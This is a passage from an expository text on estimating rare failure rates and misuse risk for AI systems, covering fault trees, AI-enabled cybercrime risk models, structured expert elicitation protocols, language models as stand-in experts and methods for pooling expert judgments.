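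More tests of the system cannot reduce the uncertainty about the shares. If the developers find ten crisis conversations in a log of 1,000, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the crisis stratum could contribute about 25 to 90 failures per 100,000. Labelling 9,000 more logged conversations would narrow this range to about 40 to 60 if the share stayed near 1%. But logs from a limited trial may not represent the people who arrive after a public release. Experts might think that the share of users in crisis could triple, which would raise the stratum's contribution to 150 failures per 100,000. The developers can check that guess only by watching early use.

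### Dependent steps and missing routes

The calculation for the dangerous dose assumes that the filter catches the model's real mistakes as often as it catches the ones the developers planted to test it. That assumption could easily be wrong. If the filter is itself a language model trained on similar text, it may share the model's misconceptions. If it missed half of the real mistakes instead of 1 in 20, dangerous doses would reach users once in 100,000 conversations, ten times as often as the developers estimated.

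The correct rule for two steps is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), so the second probability has to describe cases in which the first step has already happened. Here the developers can easily check this by running the 20 or so real wrong doses from their tests through the filter. If their estimate of the miss rate is right, the filter should miss about one. Ten misses would show that the estimate is far too low.

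Experts make the same mistake if they estimate a step without knowing what has led up to it. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) gives the example of two panels on a reactor accident. One judges how fast and how high the pressure will rise inside the containment vessel, and the other judges the pressure at which the vessel will fail. The second panel needs to know the range of pressures that the first considers relevant, so the analyst may have to consult the panels one after the other.

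Leaving out a route to failure can distort the estimate as much as ignoring dependence. The developers' tree covers users who type a question about a dose, but not a user who asks the system to translate a foreign medicine label and receives the wrong number. If that happens once in 100,000 conversations, the true rate is 11 times the estimate of one in a million, however carefully the developers measured the other steps. When the estimate is lower, even rarer omitted routes can cause an error this large.

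Random tests of the whole system give some protection against an incomplete tree, because they include routes to failure that nobody thought of. The 3,000 clean conversations limit the total failure rate to about 1 in 1,000, whatever the causes. Any claim of a lower rate, down to the tree's estimate of one in a million, depends on the tree being complete.

### How far teams disagreed about one reactor subsystem

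A European exercise, reported by Amendola in 1986 and summarised by Winkler and colleagues, measured how much an estimate depends on who draws the fault tree. Eight teams estimated the failure probability of the same auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies cooling water in a pressurised water reactor when the main supply fails. At first, the highest estimate was 25 times the lowest. The teams then compared their qualitative analyses but kept their own fault trees, and the ratio rose to 36. It fell to 9 when they adopted a common fault tree but kept their own data, and to nearly 1 when they also used common data.

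Winkler and colleagues take this as evidence that the way people break a problem down strongly affects their answer. Sharing a tree reduced the ratio by a factor of four, but sharing data reduced it by a further factor of nine, so the choice of data mattered at least as much. The final agreement is unsurprising, since the teams put the same numbers into the same tree. It also doesn't show that the result was right, because the exercise had no true value to compare with and the shared tree could have left something out.

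An analyst who commissions a single fault tree will not see this spread. A cheap precaution is to have two or three teams draw trees separately before anyone chooses one, then investigate the routes to failure that appear in only some of them.

### Risk models built on AI benchmarks

Since 2025, researchers at the risk-management organisation SaferAI have applied the same approach to crimes that AI might make easier. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of a scenario in which a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware and steals money or data. The scenario has six components: the number of groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chances of success at three successive steps, and the damage from a successful attack.

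The pilot covered only the malware step. The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, which the fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of creating the malware if that task were the hardest its language model could solve. They were told to start from a 25% chance without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. Their average estimate rose to 30–35% for the models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

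These averages come from very few people. Of the 20 experts invited, 7 answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what was asked. The remaining experts still disagreed widely. Each task also took only 15 minutes, including reading and discussion.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine complete scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. They calculate

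expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In the model, an attack has to succeed at every step, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Experts judge each step assuming the previous one succeeded. The steps are chosen from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that divides attackers' activities into 14 tactics, such as gaining access and moving through a network. The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and an expert reviewer. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty in Cybench or in BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

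The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because this alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. The procedure followed the IDEA protocol, in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

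To combine the answers, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of annual damage, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it was lower. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues found that part of the fall came from the way the simulated experts gave their ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models use a distribution whose mean is

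(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the number of attackers without AI ranges from 1 to 50, with a most likely value of 2 and a mean of 9.8. If a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 3 but gives a range of only 2 to 4, the mean falls to 3. The calculated damage then falls too, even though the expert expects more attackers.

In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities for individual steps, differing by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such errors would multiply, so if all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the full calculation, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were higher, in places by more than a factor of ten. We don't know which group was closer to the truth, and Murray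 and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Harm in the world and failures of a system

These models estimate the damage from cybercrime rather than a failure rate. The damage depends on how often a system helps criminals, how many of them try, how well their targets defend themselves and what a successful attack costs, so it could double in a year even if a company halved its system's failure rate.

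Tests of the system could still supply one of the model's factors. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues split the malware step into the chance that an attacker gains access to the AI system's dangerous abilities and the chance that an attacker with access succeeds. They asked the experts only about the chance of success, and the nine later models assume full access. For a system with safeguards, the chance of access depends on the failure rate. If the developers cut the success rate of each attempt to get past the safeguards from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts works falls from the 63% calculated earlier to about 10%. This assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker cannot switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

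Some surveys ask experts for the probability of harm directly, without splitting the estimate into steps or using test data. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The survey's examples of catastrophe included more than a million deaths and over $100 billion in losses. Assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the risks. Among the five risks they judged most severe, the highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming that organisations took practical precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10%.

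These risks can't be combined as if they were independent, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent, eighteen of them at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The survey's 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, not how far that opinion may be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The figures may help a government decide which risks to study first, but they can't serve as a prior for a chatbot's failure probability because they aren't estimates of failures per conversation.

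### The case for these models, and the doubts

The AI risk models are a response to a weakness in current practice. AI companies generally test whether a system has a dangerous ability and add safeguards if it passes a threshold. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that such test scores should be inputs to a risk estimate, because a score alone gives neither the likelihood nor the severity of harm. A risk model with explicit steps also lets a company ask which safeguard would reduce the damage most, and helps experts who disagree find the step they disagree about.

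Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that numbers are easier to prove wrong than words such as "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its builders will know they have to revise it. That is a good reason to publish numbers, though cybercrime data may be too poor to reveal smaller errors. Attackers disclose little, victims often don't report attacks, and estimates of the same statistic vary widely.

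The methodology paper also describes a test of one expert reviewer. The researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities he was due to check, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test suggests that a careful reviewer can catch a planted error, but it involved one person and does not show that the other nine values were right.

Jackson and colleagues, including Murray and other builders of the models, record the doubts of 22 experts who met to discuss AI risk modelling. One concern was that most current models assume their factors are unrelated, even though ten factors form 45 pairs that might be related. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

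Treating errors in the step estimates as unrelated can make the overall estimate much too low, even when experts condition each step on the one before, because they may be wrong about all the steps in the same direction. Suppose an expert thinks that an attacker's chance at each of ten steps is either 50% or 90%, with equal probability. If the ten chances are unrelated, the average chance of completing all the steps is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. If one unknown, such as how useful the AI system is, determines all ten chances, the average is (0.5^10 + 0.9^10)/2, or about 17%. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by taking the estimates for all factors in each simulated run from the same expert, but they leave out some likely connections, such as more criminals joining in when attacks succeed more often.

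Participants also worried about missing scenarios. Fault trees can include a "leak" term, a probability that covers all the routes the analyst has not modelled, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many such estimates may be lower bounds on the risk, which is true only if the modelled scenarios are not overestimated. Omitting scenarios matters most for a regulator who wants to show that a risk is below some limit, because that requires an upper bound.

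Splitting an estimate into more steps does not necessarily improve it. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, but as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, an expert judging whether a state's hackers will break into a network can draw on knowledge of every method they might use. If the analyst divides that question into particular methods, the estimate omits any that aren't listed. Some workshop participants thought that very detailed models would give a false sense of accuracy when there is so little data.

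The most serious doubt is that nobody has checked the estimates against outcomes. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual steps first, using uplift studies, which measure how much better novices do at a task with an AI system's help. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for such studies in advance. Such a study could test the malware step fairly directly, but experts would still have to estimate how many criminals would try and how much damage they would do.

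## Asking experts for probabilities

People who are simply asked for a probability rarely give a good one. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, conclude from psychological experiments that accurate probabilities require a structured process. People stay too close to the first number they think of, overestimate the probability of events they can easily remember, and may have an interest in a particular answer.

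Several protocols are designed to limit these errors. American nuclear regulators developed a ten-step procedure for NUREG-1150, their study of severe accidents at five power plants. In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, experts meet to agree on a probability distribution. The AI risk studies described earlier used Delphi and IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts answer privately in both methods, but only IDEA includes a group discussion. The protocols are similar but differ on whether the experts have to agree.

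### The panel and the evidence

Bedford and colleagues separate the decision-maker, who has to act on the answer, from the experts and from the analyst who questions them. The manager who decides whether to release the AI system should therefore not also serve as an expert. Like the manager, the developers have an interest in a low estimate, but they know too much about the system to leave out. A reasonable panel might have one developer, a tester, someone who handled complaints about the previous version, and two outside evaluators.

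In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) recommends four to eight experts for SHELF, because more people usually lengthen the discussion without adding much knowledge. He also advises against inviting anyone who will naturally defer to another member, which would rule out putting a developer and her boss on the same panel.

Seniority is a poor basis for choosing experts. *Who to Trust?* (Hemming and Burgman, 2018) reports that years of experience, colleagues' recommendations and self-ratings do not predict who will answer uncertain questions well. According to *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), an expert needs to know the subject, apply that knowledge to new circumstances, and express it in numbers. Many specialists can do only the first. Hemming and colleagues randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and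 asked them 14 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would be stranded. The groups' combined answers were almost always better than those of individuals.

Before a SHELF meeting, the analyst collects the evidence in a dossier and invites the experts to add to it, which keeps them from relying on what they happen to remember. For the AI system, the dossier would include failures of earlier versions, changes since the last release, and a description of the tests and the grader. If the experts' answers are to serve as a prior, the dossier should leave out the results of the 3,000 test conversations. Otherwise the analyst would count those results twice when updating the prior with Bayes' theorem.

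A dossier can introduce its own bias. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) warns that experts give more weight to whatever an analyst describes in most detail, and suggests letting them look for information themselves. The NUREG-1150 procedure partly did this. According to *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989), the experts prepared their own analyses and discussed them with the panel before being asked for probabilities.

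Experts also need practice. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a version of Delphi that asks for probability distributions, it emailed the instructions to the experts. O'Hagan reports that, judging from their answers, the experts had either not read the instructions or not understood them. In SHELF, experts first work through a practice question together.

### A question with one right answer

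"How likely is a serious error?" is a bad question, because even someone who knew every fact about the system's future could not answer it. It leaves open the points that the assessor settled before testing, such as the version and what counts as serious. A better version is:

*Suppose version 4 handles 100 million conversations with the public. In how many per 100,000, on average, would two trained reviewers both find a serious error, as the test plan defines it?*

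Asking about a large number of conversations reduces the effect of luck on experts' ranges. A system that averages two errors per 100,000 conversations has a 14% chance of making none in the next 100,000, and a 5% chance of making five or more. Experts who were asked only about the next 100,000 would have to widen their ranges to allow for luck, and the analyst might mistake the extra width for uncertainty about the system.

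Lorenz and Fritz (2026) show in *Scalable Delphi* that a small ambiguity in a question can change the answers substantially. They had language models play the experts in the ransomware study described earlier. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000, but the question did not specify whether to include victims who pay nothing. The human experts had estimated the average among victims who pay, but on each of two panels, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, the average over all victims. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

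Verbal answers are worse than numerical ones, because two experts who both choose "medium likelihood" may have very different probabilities in mind. But a number in the question can also distort the answer. O'Hagan asked people on his courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both, on average. An analyst who mentions that the company needs fewer than 10 errors per 100,000 conversations will probably get more answers close to 10.

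### Private estimates

In SHELF, Delphi and IDEA, each expert gives a first answer before hearing anyone else's number. Hanea and Hemming give the wording of IDEA's four-step question in *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol*, and the table adapts that wording to the AI system.

| Step | IDEA's wording | Version for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | "Realistically, what do you think is the lowest plausible value?" | What is the lowest plausible number of serious errors per 100,000 conversations? |
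| Highest | "Realistically, what do you think is the highest plausible value?" | What is the highest plausible number per 100,000? |
| Best estimate | "Realistically, what is your best estimate?" | What is your best estimate of the number per 100,000? |
| Confidence | "How confident are you that the interval you created … captures the true value?" | How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest? |

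Experts choose their own level of confidence, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level, usually 90%, before comparing them. IDEA does this by stretching each side of the range in proportion. For example, if an expert gives a lower limit of 2 errors per 100,000, an upper limit of 50 and a best estimate of 10, with 60% confidence in the range, converting to 90% multiplies each limit's distance from the best estimate by 1.5. The new range is −2 to 70, which includes impossible negative failure rates. Stretching the logarithms instead gives a range from about 0.9 to 112. This seems closer to what the expert meant, since both of the original limits differed from the best estimate by a factor of five.

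IDEA asks for the limits first so that experts consider extreme possibilities before settling on a best estimate. This is sensible, but the benefit may be small. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, asked members of the public to estimate percentages, giving their best estimate either first or last. The order made no significant difference in eight of nine tests of accuracy, and it did not affect calibration. Letting people choose their own level of confidence has better support. Mandel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who did so were less overconfident than those who had to give, for example, a 90% range.

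In SHELF, experts also start by giving a lowest and a highest plausible value, and then usually give a median and quartiles. An expert who gives a median of 10 errors per 100,000, with quartiles of 4 and 30, thinks the true rate is equally likely to be below 4, between 4 and 10, between 10 and 30, or above 30. O'Hagan prefers this to asking for a 95% range because people find it easier to compare equal chances than to judge a chance of 5%. But quartiles provide little information about very high failure rates, so the probability of a rate above 1,000 per 100,000 will depend mainly on the shape of the curve that the analyst fits.

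### Whether the experts must agree

After these first answers, the protocols diverge.

| Protocol | What the experts share | How they give their final answers | Must they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUREG-1150 | Their own analyses, which they discuss before giving probabilities | To a team trained in elicitation | No, the analyst combines the answers |
| SHELF | First estimates and reasons, usually face to face | As a group | Yes, on what an impartial observer would believe |
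| Classic Delphi | Anonymous summaries, with no discussion | Privately, over several rounds | Rounds continue until the answers are close enough |
| IDEA | Anonymous first estimates, then a discussion | Privately, in a second round | No, the analyst combines the answers |

Delphi has no standard threshold for how closely experts must agree before the rounds stop. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, found definitions ranging from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version doesn't need a threshold because it stops after a fixed number of rounds and combines the final answers, even if they still differ.

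Discussion helps when experts have different information or interpret the question differently. Suppose four of the five experts on the AI system estimate about 2 serious errors per 100,000 conversations, and the fifth, who handled complaints, estimates 200. She may have counted errors that the test plan treats as minor, in which case she should revise her answer. But if she has seen a kind of failure that the others haven't, they should revise theirs.

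If the disagreement persists, an agreed figure of 5 would hide that one expert in five thinks the system is a hundred times worse than the others do. Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the final distribution artificially narrow. SHELF tries to prevent this by asking the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and such an observer might still give some weight to 200. O'Hagan points out that averaging the experts' distributions instead produces one that nobody on the panel holds. For a company deciding on a release, losing a warning would be worse, so the private second answers in IDEA seem the safer choice for failure rates.

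Experts face pressure to conform even when they answer privately. In the ransomware exercise, one simulated expert understood the question correctly and answered $575,000. It then saw a summary describing one estimate as much higher than the rest, and cut its answer to $275,000. The human experts in the original study also moved their answers towards the average after feedback.

There isn't much evidence for choosing one protocol over another. Nobody has randomly assigned enough real experts to different protocols, and later checked their answers against the true ones, to find out which protocol is most accurate.

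Whatever the protocol, the analyst should keep the experts' first answers, reasons and revisions. SHELF's templates record what experts said but not who said it, so reviewers can check the reasoning and experts can still speak frankly. Many analysts keep much less. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 submissions from drug companies to the British body that assesses new treatments. Of these, 23 used expert judgment, but only four gave details of the method, such as the questionnaire.

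### Why very small probabilities are hard to judge

O'Hagan asked people on a course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow, a journey that takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. He first asked each person for a time they were sure they would not exceed, telling some to be "95% sure" and others to be "almost sure". Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. The experiment was small, but it suggests that people do not readily distinguish one very small chance from another.

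Experience with a system does not help experts much in estimating its failure rate. An expert who has read 2,000 of its conversations without seeing a serious error has learned no more about that rate than they would from a 2,000-conversation test with no serious errors.

Another problem, described by Rae and Alexander, is that experts tend to overestimate probabilities near zero. If an expert believes the failure probability is 0.01% but is prone to errors of 0.1 percentage points, a large error can only be upward, because a probability can't be negative. Experts also tend to move away from extreme answers to allow for their own ignorance. Averaging several experts' estimates does not cancel errors that are all in the same direction.

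Asking for counts helps with part of this. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, describes research in which people misjudged the meaning of a positive medical test when they saw percentages, but reasoned correctly when they saw numbers of patients. Similarly, "90 of the grader's 1,089 flags were real failures" is easier to use than the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Counts only help experts express what they know, though. They don't give experts more experience of rare failures, and memorable failures will still seem too common.

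An expert may find it easier to compare the system with a known one than to estimate its failure rate directly. Suppose reviewers found 12 serious errors in 400,000 conversations with the previous version, a rate of 3 per 100,000. An expert who thinks the new version has between a third and twice that rate is estimating 1 to 6 per 100,000. That range should be wider, because 12 errors are consistent with an old rate of about 1.5 to 5 per 100,000. The comparison can also pull the expert's estimate too close to the old rate, an effect called anchoring. Rae and Alexander give the example of someone who estimates the risk of driving a car and then of riding a motorbike, and is likely to put the two too close together. The old rate is also little help if the new version can fail in a way that the old one couldn't.

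A logarithmic scale gives equal space to 1,000, 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 failures per 100,000. Experts can then show that they might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and they can't answer zero. However, the divisions on the scale can influence the answers. O'Hagan asked people how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw a single category for fewer than 60 medals gave it an average probability of 7.7%, while those who saw it split in two gave the two parts a total of 10.4%. The group was small, but the result agrees with earlier research. If a scale has extra divisions for one in ten million and one in a hundred million, experts may therefore give those rates more probability than they have evidence for. It is better to let the experts set the ends of the scale themselves.

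### What could make someone an expert on a failure rate

Rewording the question does not help if the expert has no relevant knowledge. Strigini argues that people can learn to judge reliability only if they have seen many similar systems, found out how each one turned out, and had information that predicts reliability. On this view, we should trust an expert's claim that a system fails less than once in a billion hours only if the expert has seen similar systems that demonstrably did so, which is practically impossible. Strigini adds that it is more reasonable to trust an expert who says a system will miss such a target, because that expert may well have seen projects fail.

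Rae and Alexander consider three advantages that experts might have over other people: private information, a better understanding of causes, and a general talent for forecasting. They argue that private information is of little use for major accidents, because there are too few past cases and the new system may differ from them. A talent for forecasting can be shown only by a track record, which rare events do not provide. The remaining advantage, an understanding of causes, is strongest when a few known laws govern the outcome, as in calculating whether a structure will bear a load. They conclude that expert judgment plausibly deserves special standing only for "well understood local causal mechanisms".

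When the target failure rate is so low that nobody will ever learn the true rate, they go further and argue that an expert's probability amounts to an endorsement of the design and development process, even though it looks like a measurement.

Machine-learning systems have some mechanisms of this kind. An engineer who knows that the AI system's filter reads text but not images can say with confidence that it will miss a wrong dose in an image. But nobody can work out from a model's weights and training data how often the model will get a dose wrong. Rae and Alexander's argument therefore supports asking engineers to help draw the fault tree and judge particular safeguards, but gives much less support to asking them for the failure rate of the whole system.

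The best reply is that experts can draw on evidence other than causes. Suppose an evaluator has watched fifteen releases of similar systems and knows that failures were usually two to five times as common in use as in tests. She can use this to judge the sixteenth without understanding why any particular answer goes wrong. Someone who knows how the developers built the tests can also say what the tests leave out, such as conversations in which users upload photographs. Rae and Alexander accept that private information is useful where past data are a trustworthy guide, but they object that for major accidents the data usually aren't.

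Rae and Alexander's objection is weaker for ordinary failures of a widely used AI system than it is for reactors. At a million conversations a day, even a one-in-a-million failure will happen about 365 times a year. If the company finds and counts these failures, its experts can predict their rate for each release and learn within months whether they were right. Few people have had this practice yet, and a new training method could make earlier releases a poor guide to later ones. The objection still applies in full to catastrophic failures that have never happened.

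### Language models as stand-in experts

Most of Murray and colleagues' cybercrime scenarios used language models in place of human experts, and Lorenz and Fritz tested how well this substitution works. In their procedure, a language model plays five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. A language model also acts as the mediator, summarising the answers anonymously before the simulated experts revise them.

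The true risk of a cyberattack is unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on numbers they could check. For three benchmarks of hacking ability, they hid one AI agent's success rate and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' results and descriptions. The experts answered in one round, without discussion. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, for the two strongest commercial models in the study, both from 2025.

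| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Averaging the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

Estimated and true success rates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. Memory does not seem to explain this, because the errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the Cybench results without any evidence. But when they gave the models the other agents' scores without the agents' names, the estimates on Cybench and CyberGym were no better than noise. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing which systems the scores belonged to, which supports the view that knowledge of similar systems is evidence.

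The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The panels were also less varied than they looked. In the ransomware exercise, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points at first, and by only 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same character played by two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Agreement among five characters played by one model should therefore count as little more than one opinion, and an analyst who wants variety should use different models.

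Lorenz and Fritz also compared the models with human panels. GPT-5.1's estimates of the chance that criminals would succeed in creating malware with an AI system's help differed from one human panel's by 5 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement was worse on open-ended quantities. The humans and models estimated how many ransomware groups would be active if criminals had the most capable AI system. The human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude's was 175. In a repeat of a study of sea-level rise, both models' estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts'.

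None of these tests involved rare failures. An average error of 5 percentage points is good for a success rate of 40%, but it equals 5,000 failures per 100,000 conversations, far more than the rates a developer would want to distinguish. Simulated experts may also be wrong about the same things as the system they are judging, especially if both run on the same model. For now, a safer use of simulated experts is to try out questions before giving them to human experts. Repeating the malware study with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69, and a similar trial run could expose an ambiguity like the one in the ransomware question.

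## Combining the answers of several experts

Suppose one expert thinks the AI system makes a serious error in 1 in 1,000 conversations, and another thinks 1 in 100,000. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is about 1 in 2,000, and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1 in 10,000. If the company will release the system only if the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 5,000, its decision depends on which mean the analyst uses, because only the geometric mean is below that limit.

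### What the two averages assume

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the experts is right and we have no idea which. The chance that the next conversation fails is then 0.5 × 1/1,000 + 0.5 × 1/100,000, and almost all of it comes from the more pessimistic expert's estimate. At a million conversations a day, the company would be equally likely to have 1,000 failures a day or 10, for an average of 505. If the optimist had said one in a billion, the average would still be about 500.

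The geometric mean makes sense if both experts are estimating the same number and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It averages the logarithms of their estimates, so such errors can cancel, but not if both experts have overlooked the same kind of failure.

The choice of mean matters just as much on a larger panel. The panel described earlier gave four estimates of 2 errors per 100,000 conversations and one of 200, which came from the person who handled complaints. The geometric mean of these estimates is 5, and the arithmetic mean is 42.

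The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced this choice after asking a panel how often reactors would lose coolant through a break. The rule for combining the answers affected the group's estimates more than anything else the analysts varied, including the shape of the distributions and the correction for overconfidence. Geometric means were close to the panel's medians and broadly agreed with operating experience, while arithmetic means were significantly higher. According to the summary of an NRC public meeting, the analysts chose the geometric mean so that one panellist with an extremely high or low value would not dominate. However, the geometric mean protects only against extremely high values. If the fifth expert in the example had said 0.0002 instead of 200, the arithmetic mean would be 1.6, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.3. A single overconfident expert can therefore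 make a system look much safer when the geometric mean is used.

### Averaging whole distributions

A better method is possible when experts give ranges as well as best estimates. Suppose each expert's 90% range runs from a third of their best estimate to three times it. The geometric means of the lower and upper limits give a range of 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,300, but each expert thinks there is less than a 5% chance that the true rate lies in that range.

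The alternative is a linear opinion pool, which averages the probabilities that the two experts give to each possible failure rate. If both experts' distributions are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the pooled 90% range is about 1 in 235,000 to 1 in 425, which reflects how far apart the experts' estimates are. The pooled distribution has a median of 1 in 10,000, the same as the geometric mean of the two estimates, and a mean of about 1 in 1,600, close to their arithmetic mean. An analyst who keeps the whole distribution can report both the median and the mean.

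Keeping both opinions also lets an analyst use the test results to judge which is more likely to be right. If we ignore the ranges, a system that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 97% chance. If the system passes them all, the probability that the pessimist is right falls from 50% to about 5%, and the expected failure rate falls from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 17,000. An analyst who had already replaced the two opinions with a single figure of 1 in 10,000 could not learn this from the tests.

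*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared the methods on questions with known answers. One question asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from using the median of the pool. The pool's error was therefore about 32% smaller, although the paper reports it as 46% smaller.

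These were arithmetic averages of medians, so the result is not evidence against geometric averages. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) gives an example in which two experts have medians of 1 and 9 and equally wide distributions on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic average of the medians is 5, but the median of the pooled distribution is 3, which is also the geometric mean of the two medians.

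### Cooke's Classical Model

An equal-weight pool gives every expert the same influence, however well they judge their own uncertainty. The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s, instead weights experts by their answers to calibration questions. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes the procedure.

Experts answer about ten questions from their own field to which the analyst knows, or will soon learn, the answers. For each they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the true answers should fall into the bins in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst compares these with the actual shares, s, by calculating

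I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

This is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. For an accurate expert and N independent questions, 2N I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. If F is the cumulative distribution function, then

calibration score = 1 − F(2N I(s, p))

The score is the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance. For example, suppose one of ten answers falls below the expert's 90% range, one falls above it, and four fall in each of the two middle bins. Then I = 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.0444. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and the score is 0.83. The table compares this expert with two who are more overconfident.

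| Shares in the four bins | Answers inside the 90% ranges | 2N I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 6 of 10 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 4 of 10 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

With ten questions, nobody can score higher than 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer in each outer bin. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, acknowledge that the chi-square approximation is not very good for so few questions and can detect only large differences between experts. The score also ignores the size of a miss, so an expert whose upper limit is too low by a factor of two loses as much as one whose limit is too low by a factor of a thousand. This is a serious weakness when estimating failure rates.

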